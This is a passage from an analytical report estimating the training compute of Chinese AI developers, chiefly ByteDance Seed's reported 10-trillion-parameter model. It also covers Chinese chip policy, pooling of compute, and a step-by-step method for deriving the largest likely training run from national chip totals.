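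Moonshot's pretraining run for K3 was at least three times as large as its last one, even though the company had better methods, a shortage of serving capacity and modest revenue, all of which are supposed to make runs smaller. If K3 used 33 trillion tokens, pretraining would have occupied about 1,800 B300-equivalents for 90 days. There is no good public estimate of how many chips Moonshot had, so it is unclear whether K3 was the largest model it could have trained.

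### Alibaba and Meituan

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max is almost as large as K3, but its training run may not have been much larger than the company's previous ones. If it uses the same share of its parameters for each token as V4-Pro or K3 (73 to 90 billion) and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, it would have taken about 1.5 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Luong's estimate for Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba released in 2025, was 1.5 × 10^25. On these assumptions, Alibaba kept its pretraining compute about level for a year. Qwen3.8-Max would be a big step up only if it was trained on much more text or uses a larger share of its parameters for each token.

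Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, so a developer that can't get enough Nvidia chips does not have to give up pretraining. ByteDance has also completed the pretraining of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips, and Yicai Global reports that it sees this as groundwork for larger runs it plans to do on the next generation of those chips. If those runs succeed, ByteDance would be less exposed to the American restrictions on chips it rents abroad.

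### ByteDance's plan

ByteDance was discussing a much larger model than any of these, with more than 5 trillion parameters, according to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet LatePost on August 6, 2026. Xiang Liang, who runs Seed's foundation-model team, would lead the work with Shen Ke, who is in charge of pretraining data. The plan was at an early stage, according to the article, and ByteDance might never release the model.

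A day later, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026) attributes the story to three people with knowledge of the project. They said the model was in pretraining, which usually takes three to six months, and that its exact size would become clear only later.

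The two reports may describe the same project, but they disagree about whether ByteDance had started. The remark about size is also odd, since developers normally fix the number of parameters before pretraining begins. They can enlarge a model partway through, for instance by copying its experts and training the copies to do different things. Alternatively, Seed may still have been running smaller trials to choose a design, and some of the sources may have counted these as pretraining. In that case, ByteDance was less committed than the headlines suggested.

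### Why ByteDance would take the risk

Seed's language models did badly in the first half of 2026. It released Seed 2.0 in February to a limited response, at almost the same time as Zhipu released GLM-5, which many people considered the first Chinese model comparable to Anthropic's Opus series. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) describes the awe and alarm that followed K3's release in July. K3 soon ranked above every closed model in a blind coding comparison. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), a sceptical commentary, notes that ByteDance's best language model placed 21st in a global ranking where K3 was second and Qwen3.8-Max fourth. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff that the gap with the leading foreign models had widened.

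The company was particularly late in coding, and this had started to affect sales. 陈 and 高 report that its cloud business, Volcano Engine, has about half of the Chinese market for access to models. In June, customers' use of its Doubao models was 28 to 40% below target. More than half of the tokens came from models that make videos and images, and growth in video was slowing, while Zhipu and Moonshot were gaining customers through their coding tools.

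ByteDance copied some of what had worked for its rivals. It hired Guo Daya, a leading researcher from DeepSeek, and put him in charge of its coding research. But people at the company told LatePost that many Seed teams had concluded they would not get ahead by chasing competitors at the existing model size. These teams wanted to jump to a model several times the size of anyone else's, which a person close to Seed described as "like a gamble."

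Seed's video model, Seedance, gave the company reason to think the risk of a larger pretraining run might be worth taking. In 2025 most developers of video models expected little gain from further pretraining and moved their effort to post-training. Kuaishou tried a larger model and then abandoned the approach. Seed instead put more money and compute into pretraining. After nearly a year of work it released Seedance 2.0, which has 200 billion parameters and quickly gained a reputation as the best video model in the world.

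One success is limited evidence, and the two projects are very different. Seedance's core algorithm team had just over ten people. A language model with trillions of parameters needs far more chips, data and engineering, as well as cooperation between departments that ByteDance used to make compete with one another. ByteDance's managers have been trying to end that competition and combine teams that do the same work.

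ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has made it easier for Seed to take the risk. In late July he told a meeting of the whole team that he could accept its models lagging the industry for a while and that it should aim for the upper limit of intelligence. He agreed that coding was important but warned the team not to let it dictate everything. He also ruled out distillation, which Zhu Wenjia later defended in public. Because Seed can't distil and doesn't have to top the rankings next month, it has more reason to spend half a year on one very large model. 钛媒体 reports that Zhang had been spending about half his working time on Seed since the second half of 2025, so a change of mind among his subordinates would probably not be enough to end the project.

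ByteDance also has the money. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, about four times as much as in 2025. Most of that would not go to one model, but a shortage of funds is unlikely to stop ByteDance from training a larger one.

### How much compute 10 trillion parameters would take

Total size is a poor guide to the training compute for this model too. A 10-trillion-parameter model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as K3. ByteDance would then have the largest model in China by total parameters, but its training run would not be clearly larger than K3's.

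It would probably use more active parameters than that. V4-Pro uses 3% of its parameters for each token and K3 uses 3.7%. At 2 to 4%, it would have 200 to 400 billion active parameters. The number of tokens is less certain. DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro, and Seed estimates that the leading American developers use nearly 200 trillion, at least half of them synthetic. A range of 50 to 200 trillion seems reasonable.

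| Training tokens | FLOP with 200 billion active parameters | FLOP with 400 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 200 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 |

A model with 5 trillion parameters and the same share of them active would take half as much. The smallest figure in the table is at least twice the top of the range for K3, and the largest is about 50 times the figure for V4-Pro's pretraining.

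These would be large runs by American standards too. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, though the largest may have used more. 凤凰网科技 reports industry guesses that Mythos 5 has about 8 trillion parameters and Fable 5 about 5 trillion, but Anthropic has not published either number.

Anthropic's disclosure also casts some doubt on Seed's estimate of 200 trillion tokens. A developer that stayed under 10^26 FLOP while training on that much text could afford at most 83 billion active parameters:

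10^26 ÷ (6 × 200 trillion) ≈ 83 billion

That is fewer than K3 has. So either most Claude models are smaller than people think, or only the very largest runs typically use 200 trillion tokens, or Seed's estimate is too high. If the estimate is too high, ByteDance may need less text to compete than it believes, and the lower rows of the table become less likely.

None of these runs would come near Seed's compute ceiling. At 30% utilisation, a 90-day run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP needs about 5,000 B300-equivalents, and one of 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP needs about 41,000. Those are 1.5% and 12% of the 350,000 that Pilz and Khan estimate Seed has at the end of 2026. Seed had fewer in August. If it had half as many then, the largest run would have used just under a quarter of them over 90 days, or about an eighth over six months.

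The utilisation assumption looks fair for ByteDance. 钛媒体 reports Zhu as saying that MegaScale, the training system ByteDance built in 2023, achieves more than 55% utilisation. At the time, developers usually measured utilisation against a chip's 16-bit rating, so this is equivalent to about 28% of the 8-bit rating used here.

ByteDance's plan is therefore good evidence that it wants a much larger run, though not necessarily the largest its chips allow. Seed's chips would allow a run about eight times as large as the most ambitious version in the table.

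### What the extra parameters are for

ByteDance has reasons to want a larger model, rather than a smaller one trained on more text, which could use just as much compute. Zhu argues that small models can do routine tasks well but reach a limit on rare ones, and that larger models are better at picking out the valuable parts of their training data.

Some outside evidence supports this, at least for knowledge. *JFinBench* compares nine open-weight models on Japanese financial exams, where most mistakes come from missing knowledge. Scores rise with total parameters (a correlation of 0.82), so size statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. But an updated DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash beat three models with about twice as many parameters, including Moonshot's K2.6. Nine models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of newer data and methods, since developers often change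 all three at once.

ByteDance faces the same uncertainty. It may find that a model with 5 trillion parameters does nearly as well as one with 10 trillion and is much easier to serve. Doubao already has hundreds of millions of users, and ByteDance would need a great many chips to serve them all with a model that has 400 billion active parameters.

### Whether there is enough text

钛媒体 argues that ByteDance may not have enough data for such a model. It cites DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, under which training data should grow in proportion to model size, and an Epoch AI estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of good public text written by people.

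Whether this is a serious obstacle depends on which parameters one counts. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, the 400 billion active parameters would require only 8 trillion tokens, which ByteDance surely has, while all 10 trillion parameters would require 200 trillion. The ratio doesn't determine which count to use for a mixture-of-experts model, and the best number of tokens is probably somewhere in between.

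Developers use more text than the rule recommends. If ByteDance used as many tokens per active parameter as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, it would need about 135 trillion tokens for a model with 200 billion active parameters and about 270 trillion for one with 400 billion. The second figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of all public text, much of which is in languages or on subjects that ByteDance might want less of.

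A data shortage is therefore unlikely to prevent a 10-trillion-parameter model, but it could mean that the run uses less compute than the model's size suggests. Zhu thinks the leaders use 200 trillion tokens, and he said that Chinese developers are several-fold behind. If Seed has about 50 trillion good tokens, the run would take 6 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, at the bottom of the range.

Seed is trying to get more data by buying it, building its own systems to collect and filter it, and learning to generate it. But generating 100 trillion usable tokens could take about 10^26 FLOP, as much as one of the smaller runs in the table. Seed has enough chips to both generate the data and train on it, but time is a greater difficulty because it has to produce and check the data before the model can learn from it. If Seed started pretraining in August, it would have had to start with the data it had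 by then and add the rest during the run.

### The model since August

ByteDance reorganised its Seed foundation-model team later that month, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). LatePost had already reported that Seed was redistributing responsibilities and resources for the new model, so the reorganisation suggests that ByteDance was acting on the plan.

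If pretraining began around the start of August and takes three to six months, it should finish between early November and early February. On December 3, Zhu said that Seed's next model would have to be significantly larger. According to 邓 and 张, he also said that ByteDance had not invested in any other company that builds general-purpose models because it wanted to concentrate its resources on scaling its own. Zhu's remarks are the best confirmation of the plan so far because they come from a named manager speaking in public, but they confirm only that ByteDance plans a larger model, not the figure of 10 trillion.

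Zhu's remarks are consistent with a run that is still going on, one that ByteDance has restarted at a smaller size, or one that it has yet to begin in earnest. Both original reports relied on anonymous sources and were worded to allow for changes to the project. A very large run can also fail for technical reasons. DeepSeek had repeated jumps in the error while training V4-Pro, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as the reported ByteDance model, and a team that loses two months to such problems may decide to release a smaller model instead.

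The American rule on rented chips adds another risk. If Seed is training the model on a cluster in Southeast Asia, the data centre must get a licence by mid-February, just after the longest pretraining schedule would end. The rule might therefore disrupt post-training even if pretraining finishes in time.

If ByteDance keeps the model closed, as it does its main Doubao models, outsiders may not know how large the run was even after the model is released. They could roughly guess the number of active parameters from the model's price and speed, but they would still have to guess the number of tokens, which alone changes the estimated size of the run by a factor of four in the table above.

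## State goals and the pooling of compute

Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance chose the size of their own models, but the Chinese government can influence such choices by setting goals, steering companies towards Chinese chips, paying for data centres or making companies combine their compute. These measures do not all lead to larger models. A switch to Chinese chips, for instance, can increase the country's total compute while making its largest training run smaller.

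### What AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan ask for

In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set out AI Plus, a programme for spreading AI through the economy. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In the section on models, the State Council calls for research into more efficient training and for work on several technical approaches at once. It also wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which would help a developer planning a very large training run.

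The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, runs to 2030. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to advance AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It promises only feasibility studies for ultra-large clusters. It commits more firmly to cutting the cost of compute for small and medium-sized companies, partly by buying computing services and encouraging companies to lease capacity.

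Neither document sets a target for the size of a model or a training run. If AI Plus works, developers will need more chips to serve customers, which could leave fewer for training, but they will also have more revenue to buy chips.

### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Kyle Chan (2026) argues that policymakers want wide use of AI rather than AGI, citing AI Plus and a 2017 national plan with similar aims. He also points to a new $138 billion state venture capital fund whose key targets include AI in robots and other machines. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly reads the Five-Year Plan as putting broad deployment ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research.

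The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* disagrees. It describes frontier breakthroughs and wide use as mutually supporting pillars of the same policy. Its evidence includes a 2018 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, at which Xi Jinping treated frontier breakthroughs as a source of national power. It also cites AGI programmes that Beijing's city government and several provinces have set up since 2020, and what it calls AGI-linked targets in AI Plus.

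AI Plus is weak evidence, since its numerical targets concern devices and agents. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) also describes the Five-Year Plan, issued seven months after AI Plus, as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* sets out both sides. On 2018, its sceptic replies that Beijing's priorities in those years were uses such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation.

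The new mention of AGI is better evidence of growing interest, but the Chinese term is ambiguous. In DigiChina's *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose" AI, which refers to the range of things a system can do rather than human-like intelligence. She also notes that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and concludes that officials consider it worth pursuing over several years but not urgent.

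The Wire China argues that the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 showed that people were wrong to infer from Beijing's interest in economic uses that China was not pursuing AGI. But these models are better evidence of what Moonshot and Zhipu want than of what officials want. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), Moonshot got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital for training K3.

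Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips is better evidence of its goals than the wording of its plans. The H200s reportedly held up in Hong Kong amount to roughly three times the average stock of the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance. An official who expected the most capable model of 2027 to decide the contest with the United States would probably have let them in. One who expected the contest to last into the 2030s might have kept them out to give Chinese chipmakers customers, even if AGI was the final goal. The decision therefore suggests that a very large training run in the next year or two is not Beijing's first priority, but it leaves Beijing's long-term goals unclear.

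Luong leaves open whether the Chinese approach is a real preference or an adaptation to scarce chips. This matters less for a forecast of the next few years than what officials do about chips and data centres.

### Subsidies for data centres

The government has mostly influenced companies through prices. Charles Sun of Yale, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, writes that it makes Chinese hardware cheaper and rewards companies for using it, but does not tell them which models to build. The finance ministry has proposed that government bodies treat domestic products as 20% cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids. Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips partly because public-sector customers effectively require it.

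Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centres' power bills by up to half. This would do little to make a large run affordable. The run of 10^26 FLOP priced earlier takes about 70 million H100-hours and costs $140 million. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs eight cents a kilowatt-hour, power costs about $8 million. Halving that would save $4 million, or 3% of the run's total cost. The subsidy matters more for Chinese chips, which generally need more electricity for the same work.

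Subsidised data centres may also be of little use to a frontier developer. In the same three provinces, companies used only 20 to 30% of data-centre capacity. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. She says the Five-Year Plan is meant to stop this by giving central planners more say over where data centres are built.

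Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, reports a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres that would rely mostly on Chinese chips. If the plan goes ahead, its effect on the largest training run will depend on how well those chips work for pretraining.

### Training on Chinese chips

Epoch AI searched 1,604 job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba for signs of how developers use Chinese chips. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that one ByteDance job required experience with Nvidia's software and another favoured people who knew Huawei's Ascend chips or Cambricon's, another Chinese chipmaker. Zhipu advertised that it had trained GLM-Image entirely on Chinese chips. But that model has only 16 billion parameters, probably 10 to 100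 times fewer than Zhipu's largest.

Wu and colleagues' "best guess" is that developers use Chinese chips fairly often for serving but rarely for pretraining large models. This is an informed judgement, because job advertisements show what skills a company wants but not how many chips it has or how it uses them. It fits Blablová and Rahman's finding a year earlier that ByteDance and Tencent planned to serve models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

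Software is a large part of the reason. Most developers program Nvidia's chips with its CUDA software, which is 12 years older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Developers describe CANN as poorly documented and prone to crashes. One researcher estimates that moving an established project to Huawei's Ascend chips adds at least 50% to its time and expense (ChinaTechNews.com, *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready*, 2026). With a fixed budget, that would reduce a project to two-thirds of its size. But some of the extra work is adapting code, and a company would not have to repeat all of it for its next model.

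Faults also do more damage in pretraining than in serving. A chip that fails while serving interrupts a few users, and other chips can take over. In pretraining, all the chips depend on one another, so one failure can stop the whole run and force it back to the last saved copy. If each chip failed once in five years, a run on 50,000 chips would have a failure about every 53 minutes, or every 26 minutes if chips failed twice as often.

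These problems have not prevented large runs on Chinese chips. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 used 50,000 of them, and in December 2026 China Telecom released a model with 285 billion parameters for which it did everything from pretraining to serving on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (정, 2026) reports that the company sped up training by 15 to 30% by fitting the model and software to the chips. Each 910C is rated at about 7.5 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% utilisation, 8,192 of them could perform 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about one and a half times the compute of V4-Pro's pretraining. Huawei's large clusters have often achieved lower utilisation, and China Telecom's model may have needed much less compute.

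A push towards Chinese chips could reduce the size of a developer's largest training run if they replace Nvidia chips rather than add to them. Suppose a developer has 30,000 B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips for training and 10,000 of Chinese chips for serving. It then loses 10,000 B300-equivalents of Nvidia chips that it was renting abroad, and buys another 30,000 of Chinese chips. Its total compute rises by half, from 40,000 to 60,000 B300-equivalents, but the largest run it can do on Nvidia chips shrinks by a third. Its 40,000 B300-equivalents of Chinese chips would not allow a larger run if they achieved only half the utilisation of the Nvidia chips.

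If the developer had kept its Nvidia chips and had been using half of them for serving, it could have moved that work to the new Chinese chips and doubled the number of Nvidia chips available for training. This was the more likely outcome while Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips freely. Now Washington is restricting rentals and Beijing is restricting imports, so it has become more likely that Chinese chips will replace Nvidia chips instead of adding to them. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans.

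### The case for one national project

The Chinese government could also try to offset the shortage by putting most of the country's AI chips into one project. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, considers this possibility in *Why America Wins*, which explains why the United States stays ahead in the group's scenario of the next few years. The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China had about 15%. But the American chips were divided among many companies. Google, which probably had the most, had about 15% of the world total, and OpenAI had 5 to 10%.

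In the scenario, China starts combining its compute in 2026 and nearly finishes by 2027, when one project has 10% of the world's compute. The leading American company has 15 to 20% by then, so it would have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese project, despite a fivefold gap between the two countries. The AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China, because China centralises quickly in the scenario while the United States barely centralises.

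Pilz and Khan's estimates for the end of 2026 suggest that pooling would achieve less. The table assumes that ByteDance's Seed is one of the top five Chinese developers and that 250,000 of its chips are in the rented cluster in Southeast Asia.

| Who controls the chips | B300-equivalents | 90-day ceiling (FLOP) | Share of an average top-five US developer's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average top-five Chinese developer | 130,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 9% |
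| ByteDance Seed | 350,000 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 26% |
| All five together | 650,000 | 7.6 × 10^27 | 47% |
| All five, without Seed's Southeast Asian cluster | 400,000 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 29% |

Pooling would give the project five times as many chips as the average company in the group, but less than twice as many as Seed already has. Beijing also can't easily commandeer chips in an American-owned data centre abroad. Without those chips, the pool is only 14% larger than Seed's own stock, and other companies rent chips abroad too.

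Seed has no obvious need to pool compute, since even the most ambitious version of its planned model would use only about an eighth of its compute ceiling. Pooling would make a much bigger difference to a company like DeepSeek, which has good researchers and perhaps 35,000 B300-equivalents.

### Joining different chips at separate sites

The pooled ceilings in the table also assume, wrongly, that chips from five companies would work together as well as chips in one building. If pooling lowered utilisation from 30% to 16%, a run on all 650,000 chips would be no larger than one Seed could do alone.

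Distance is one reason to expect such a drop. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and two sites training it together would have to exchange adjustments for all of them at every step. At two bytes per parameter, that is 3.2 terabytes. A line carrying a terabit a second would take about 26 seconds to send it, longer than the 22 seconds each step would last in a 90-day run. Faster lines, compression and less frequent exchanges all help, but engineers would have to make them work between dozens of sites not built for joint training.

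The companies also own different chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has developed software that supports 35 kinds of chip from 21 manufacturers, 정 reports, which makes it easier to move a model from one kind to another. But slow chips still hold up fast ones when they train the same model. A national project would probably do better to pretrain on its best Nvidia cluster and use the other chips for separate work, such as generating data or attempts for reinforcement learning. That would improve the final model but would not make the pretraining run much larger.

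### Rivalry between companies

Whoever ran a single project would also have to choose whose model to train. The companies that gave up their chips would still have customers to serve, and shareholders in Zhipu and MiniMax invested in them as competitors, not as suppliers to someone else's project. The field is also growing: in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, Osawa describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry that are now building their own models from scratch.

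Government policy partly encourages the division of compute among companies. Wu and colleagues note that provinces compete by subsidising local companies, each hoping for its own champion. In the Five-Year Plan, the central government promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and distribute funds on national projects. It could pool compute in an emergency, but forcing ByteDance and Alibaba to hand over their chips would damage two of the companies it relies on to spread AI.

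### What the government is pooling

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of Chinese companies combining their chips to train one model, although the AI Futures Project's scenario has this starting in 2026. A secret project is possible, but if companies that sell computing power to the public lost several hundred thousand chips to it, the loss would be hard to hide.

The government is pooling compute to make it more widely available, rather than to train larger models. The Five-Year Plan includes common standards for connecting data centres and sharing their capacity, and Schaefer describes a national network that would send jobs to underused sites. In July, officials and engineers presented a decades-long effort to make computing power as easy to get as electricity, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). Such a network can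 send many small jobs to separate sites without the fast connections those sites would need to train one model together.

A large cluster at a single site would do more to increase the size of the largest training run. Global Times' *China's AI computing power breaks new ground at WAIC* (2026) reports that Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, showed a system with 100,000 Chinese chips in July. JD Cloud and the chipmaker Moore Threads plan to build a cluster of the same size for training and serving models and open it to companies in many industries, according to Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026).

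If the chips in such a cluster were as fast as the Ascend 910C and reached 30% utilisation, it could perform 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 18 times V4-Pro's pretraining. The government could pay for one developer to use all of it for three months without taking chips from anyone else. But a cluster shared by a hundred companies would add to China's total compute without making any single training run larger.

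## Turning a projected maximum into an expected largest run

Published projections of Chinese AI up to 2030 mostly forecast how many chips the country will have. To estimate the largest training run from that, a forecaster also has to estimate what share of the country's compute goes to one developer, and what share of that developer's compute goes to one model. For ByteDance's Seed team at the end of 2026, a rough calculation puts the largest run at 4 to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, or 10 to 23% of what all its chips could do in 90 days.

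### What the published projections assume

The most detailed projection also gives a single model the largest share of compute. In *Compute Forecast*, written for the AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) expects the world's AI chips to equal 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. He projects that China will have about 13% of them, use 90% of its share to develop AGI and combine that work in one national effort.

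Dean gives no figure for a Chinese training run, but has the leading American company using 40% of its compute for training runs until 2027 and 20% by the end of that year. If a Chinese project with 12% of the world's compute also used 20% of its share for training runs, it could put about 7 × 10^27 FLOP into its best model in the last five months of 2027.

That is probably far too high, because Dean's figures for American runs were too high as well. Dean expected the leading company to finish a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP in February 2026, but most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a fortieth of that. The chip forecast was much more accurate. Dean predicted that the leading company would have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around that time, and Anthropic had at least a million at the end of 2025. Most of the error was therefore in Dean's estimate of the share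 of compute that goes to one model, which Dean labels a best guess.

Other projections give national totals without dividing them among developers or training runs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that China's share of the world's AI computing power, measured in gigawatts, will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026 and about a million a year by 2028 if it uses only Chinese-made memory. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, it would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030.

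Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios, one in which the US government tightens export controls and stops distillation, and one in which it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in the policy it recommends.

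*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that China has enough chips to match leading American training runs of about 100,000 chips, and possibly to keep pace as those runs grow to 300,000 or 500,000. It projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030. The paper compares a whole country's chips with one company's cluster, so it describes what China could do if somebody pooled them.

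Blablová and Rahman come closest to explaining why the largest run would use less than the total compute. In July 2025 they calculated that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year, about the output of 400,000 Ascend 910Cs at their full rated speed. But they doubted that these chips could produce leading models, because dozens of developers share them, much of the work is serving existing models, and large Huawei clusters have had poor utilisation.

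### From national compute to one model

A forecaster can include most of these reductions in one calculation:

largest run = national compute × leading developer's share × part used for research × part used for final runs × largest model's part

Published estimates of China's share of AI compute differ by more than a factor of two. ChinaTalk puts it at an eighth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use through the cloud. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in China. Europe 2031 puts the share at about 5% in H100-equivalents, which is lower than its figure in gigawatts because Chinese chips do less work for the same power.

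ChinaTalk's figure suits this purpose best because developers can train on rented chips. Adding Huawei's 2026 output to it gives about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4 million B300-equivalents. Pilz and Khan's estimate of 350,000 for Seed would be a quarter of the 1.4 million.

| Step | Value | Basis | FLOP left |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's chips, used for a year | 1.4 million B300-equivalents | Rough estimate | 6.6 × 10^28 |
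| Seed's share | 25% | Estimate of Seed's chips | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Part used for research | 50% | Assumed | 8 × 10^27 |
| Part used for final runs | 10 to 23% | Measured at three other companies | 0.8 to 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Largest model's part | 50% | Assumed | 4 to 9 × 10^26 |

All the steps use 30% utilisation. Errors in the national total don't affect the result for Seed, because the second step returns to an estimate of Seed's own chips. The total matters only for someone starting from a national projection.

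The two factors of one half multiply to a quarter, which roughly cancels the four 90-day periods in a year. The largest run is therefore about the same fraction of the 90-day ceiling as final runs are of research compute.

The final-run share is the only one anyone has measured directly. Denain and Wu measured it in money rather than FLOP, but this is less of a problem here than it sounds because money mostly buys chip time. Multiplying Seed's chip time by the share of spending therefore gives the chip time for final runs, and 30% is a reasonable utilisation for those runs. The larger uncertainty is whether ByteDance divides its research compute the way OpenAI, MiniMax or Zhipu does.

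The assumption that half of Seed's compute goes to research could easily be wrong. Dean estimates that OpenAI used about a third of its compute to serve customers in 2024, and DeepSeek reportedly uses more than 70% of its for training. But Seed has to serve Doubao's hundreds of millions of users and run a very popular video model. If it used 70% for research anyway, the estimate would rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

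The evidence on the largest model's share is slightly better. Denain and Wu estimate that the video generator Hailuo 02 took about 40% of MiniMax's training compute for 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 80% of the pretraining compute for the two V4 models, or 60% if V4.1-Flash is included. Seed trains video, image and speech models as well as language models, so half is probably not too low for its largest model's share.

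The uncertainty about Seed's chips affects the result more. Across Pilz and Khan's 80% interval, with the other steps unchanged, the result ranges from 2 × 10^26 to 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Checking the correction against known runs

The same steps work well for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s for a year, used 70% of their time for research and put 80% of its final-run compute into V4-Pro, the expected run is 1.0 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro's pretraining used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and its total would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if post-training used the same amount. The agreement is partly luck, because nobody outside DeepSeek knows how many chips it had.

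The correction leaves the estimate for Anthropic too high. Applying the shares used for Seed to a million H100-equivalents gives 4.5 × 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26, and an outside guess for one of its largest is 3 × 10^26. Some of the difference arises because Anthropic had fewer chips for most of the year before it released those models. But a developer with many chips also seems to put a smaller share of them into its largest model.

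Seed resembles Anthropic more than DeepSeek in this respect. Its 350,000 B300-equivalents equal about 875,000 H100s, slightly fewer than Anthropic had a year earlier. A single estimate for Seed should therefore be near the bottom of the range, at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, or a tenth of Seed's projected maximum.

### ByteDance's plan and the rest of the gap

ByteDance's reported 10-trillion-parameter model would take between 6 × 10^25 and 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain. The geometric mean of those bounds is 1.7 × 10^26, about one twenty-fourth of Seed's 90-day ceiling at the end of 2026. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that ByteDance chose to keep the model small.

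Ordinary division of compute explains a factor of about seven, using the middle of the 4 to 9 × 10^26 range. This leaves a factor of three and a half unexplained. Seed also had fewer chips when the run reportedly began in August, and if it had half as many, the unexplained factor falls to less than two. The estimate for the planned model covers only pretraining, whereas the measured shares include post-training, so the remaining gap disappears if post-training takes as much compute as pretraining.

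These inputs are too rough to rule out a slight preference for smaller runs. For example, if the model has 5 trillion parameters instead of 10 trillion, its run would be half as large, leaving a factor of about two unexplained. Even then, such a preference would explain much less of the gap than the need to serve customers, run experiments and train other models.

### Why one ambitious developer matters

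All of this describes a typical company, but a forecast of the largest run depends on what an outlier does. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that training compute is very unevenly distributed, with only about three notable models in the median year having used more than a tenth as much compute as the largest.

The company with the largest run doesn't necessarily have the most chips either. By Dean's estimates, xAI had about 2% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024, against 5% for OpenAI and 6% for Google's work on AGI. Yet xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

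Suppose each of five Chinese developers has a 30% chance of training near its practical limit, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

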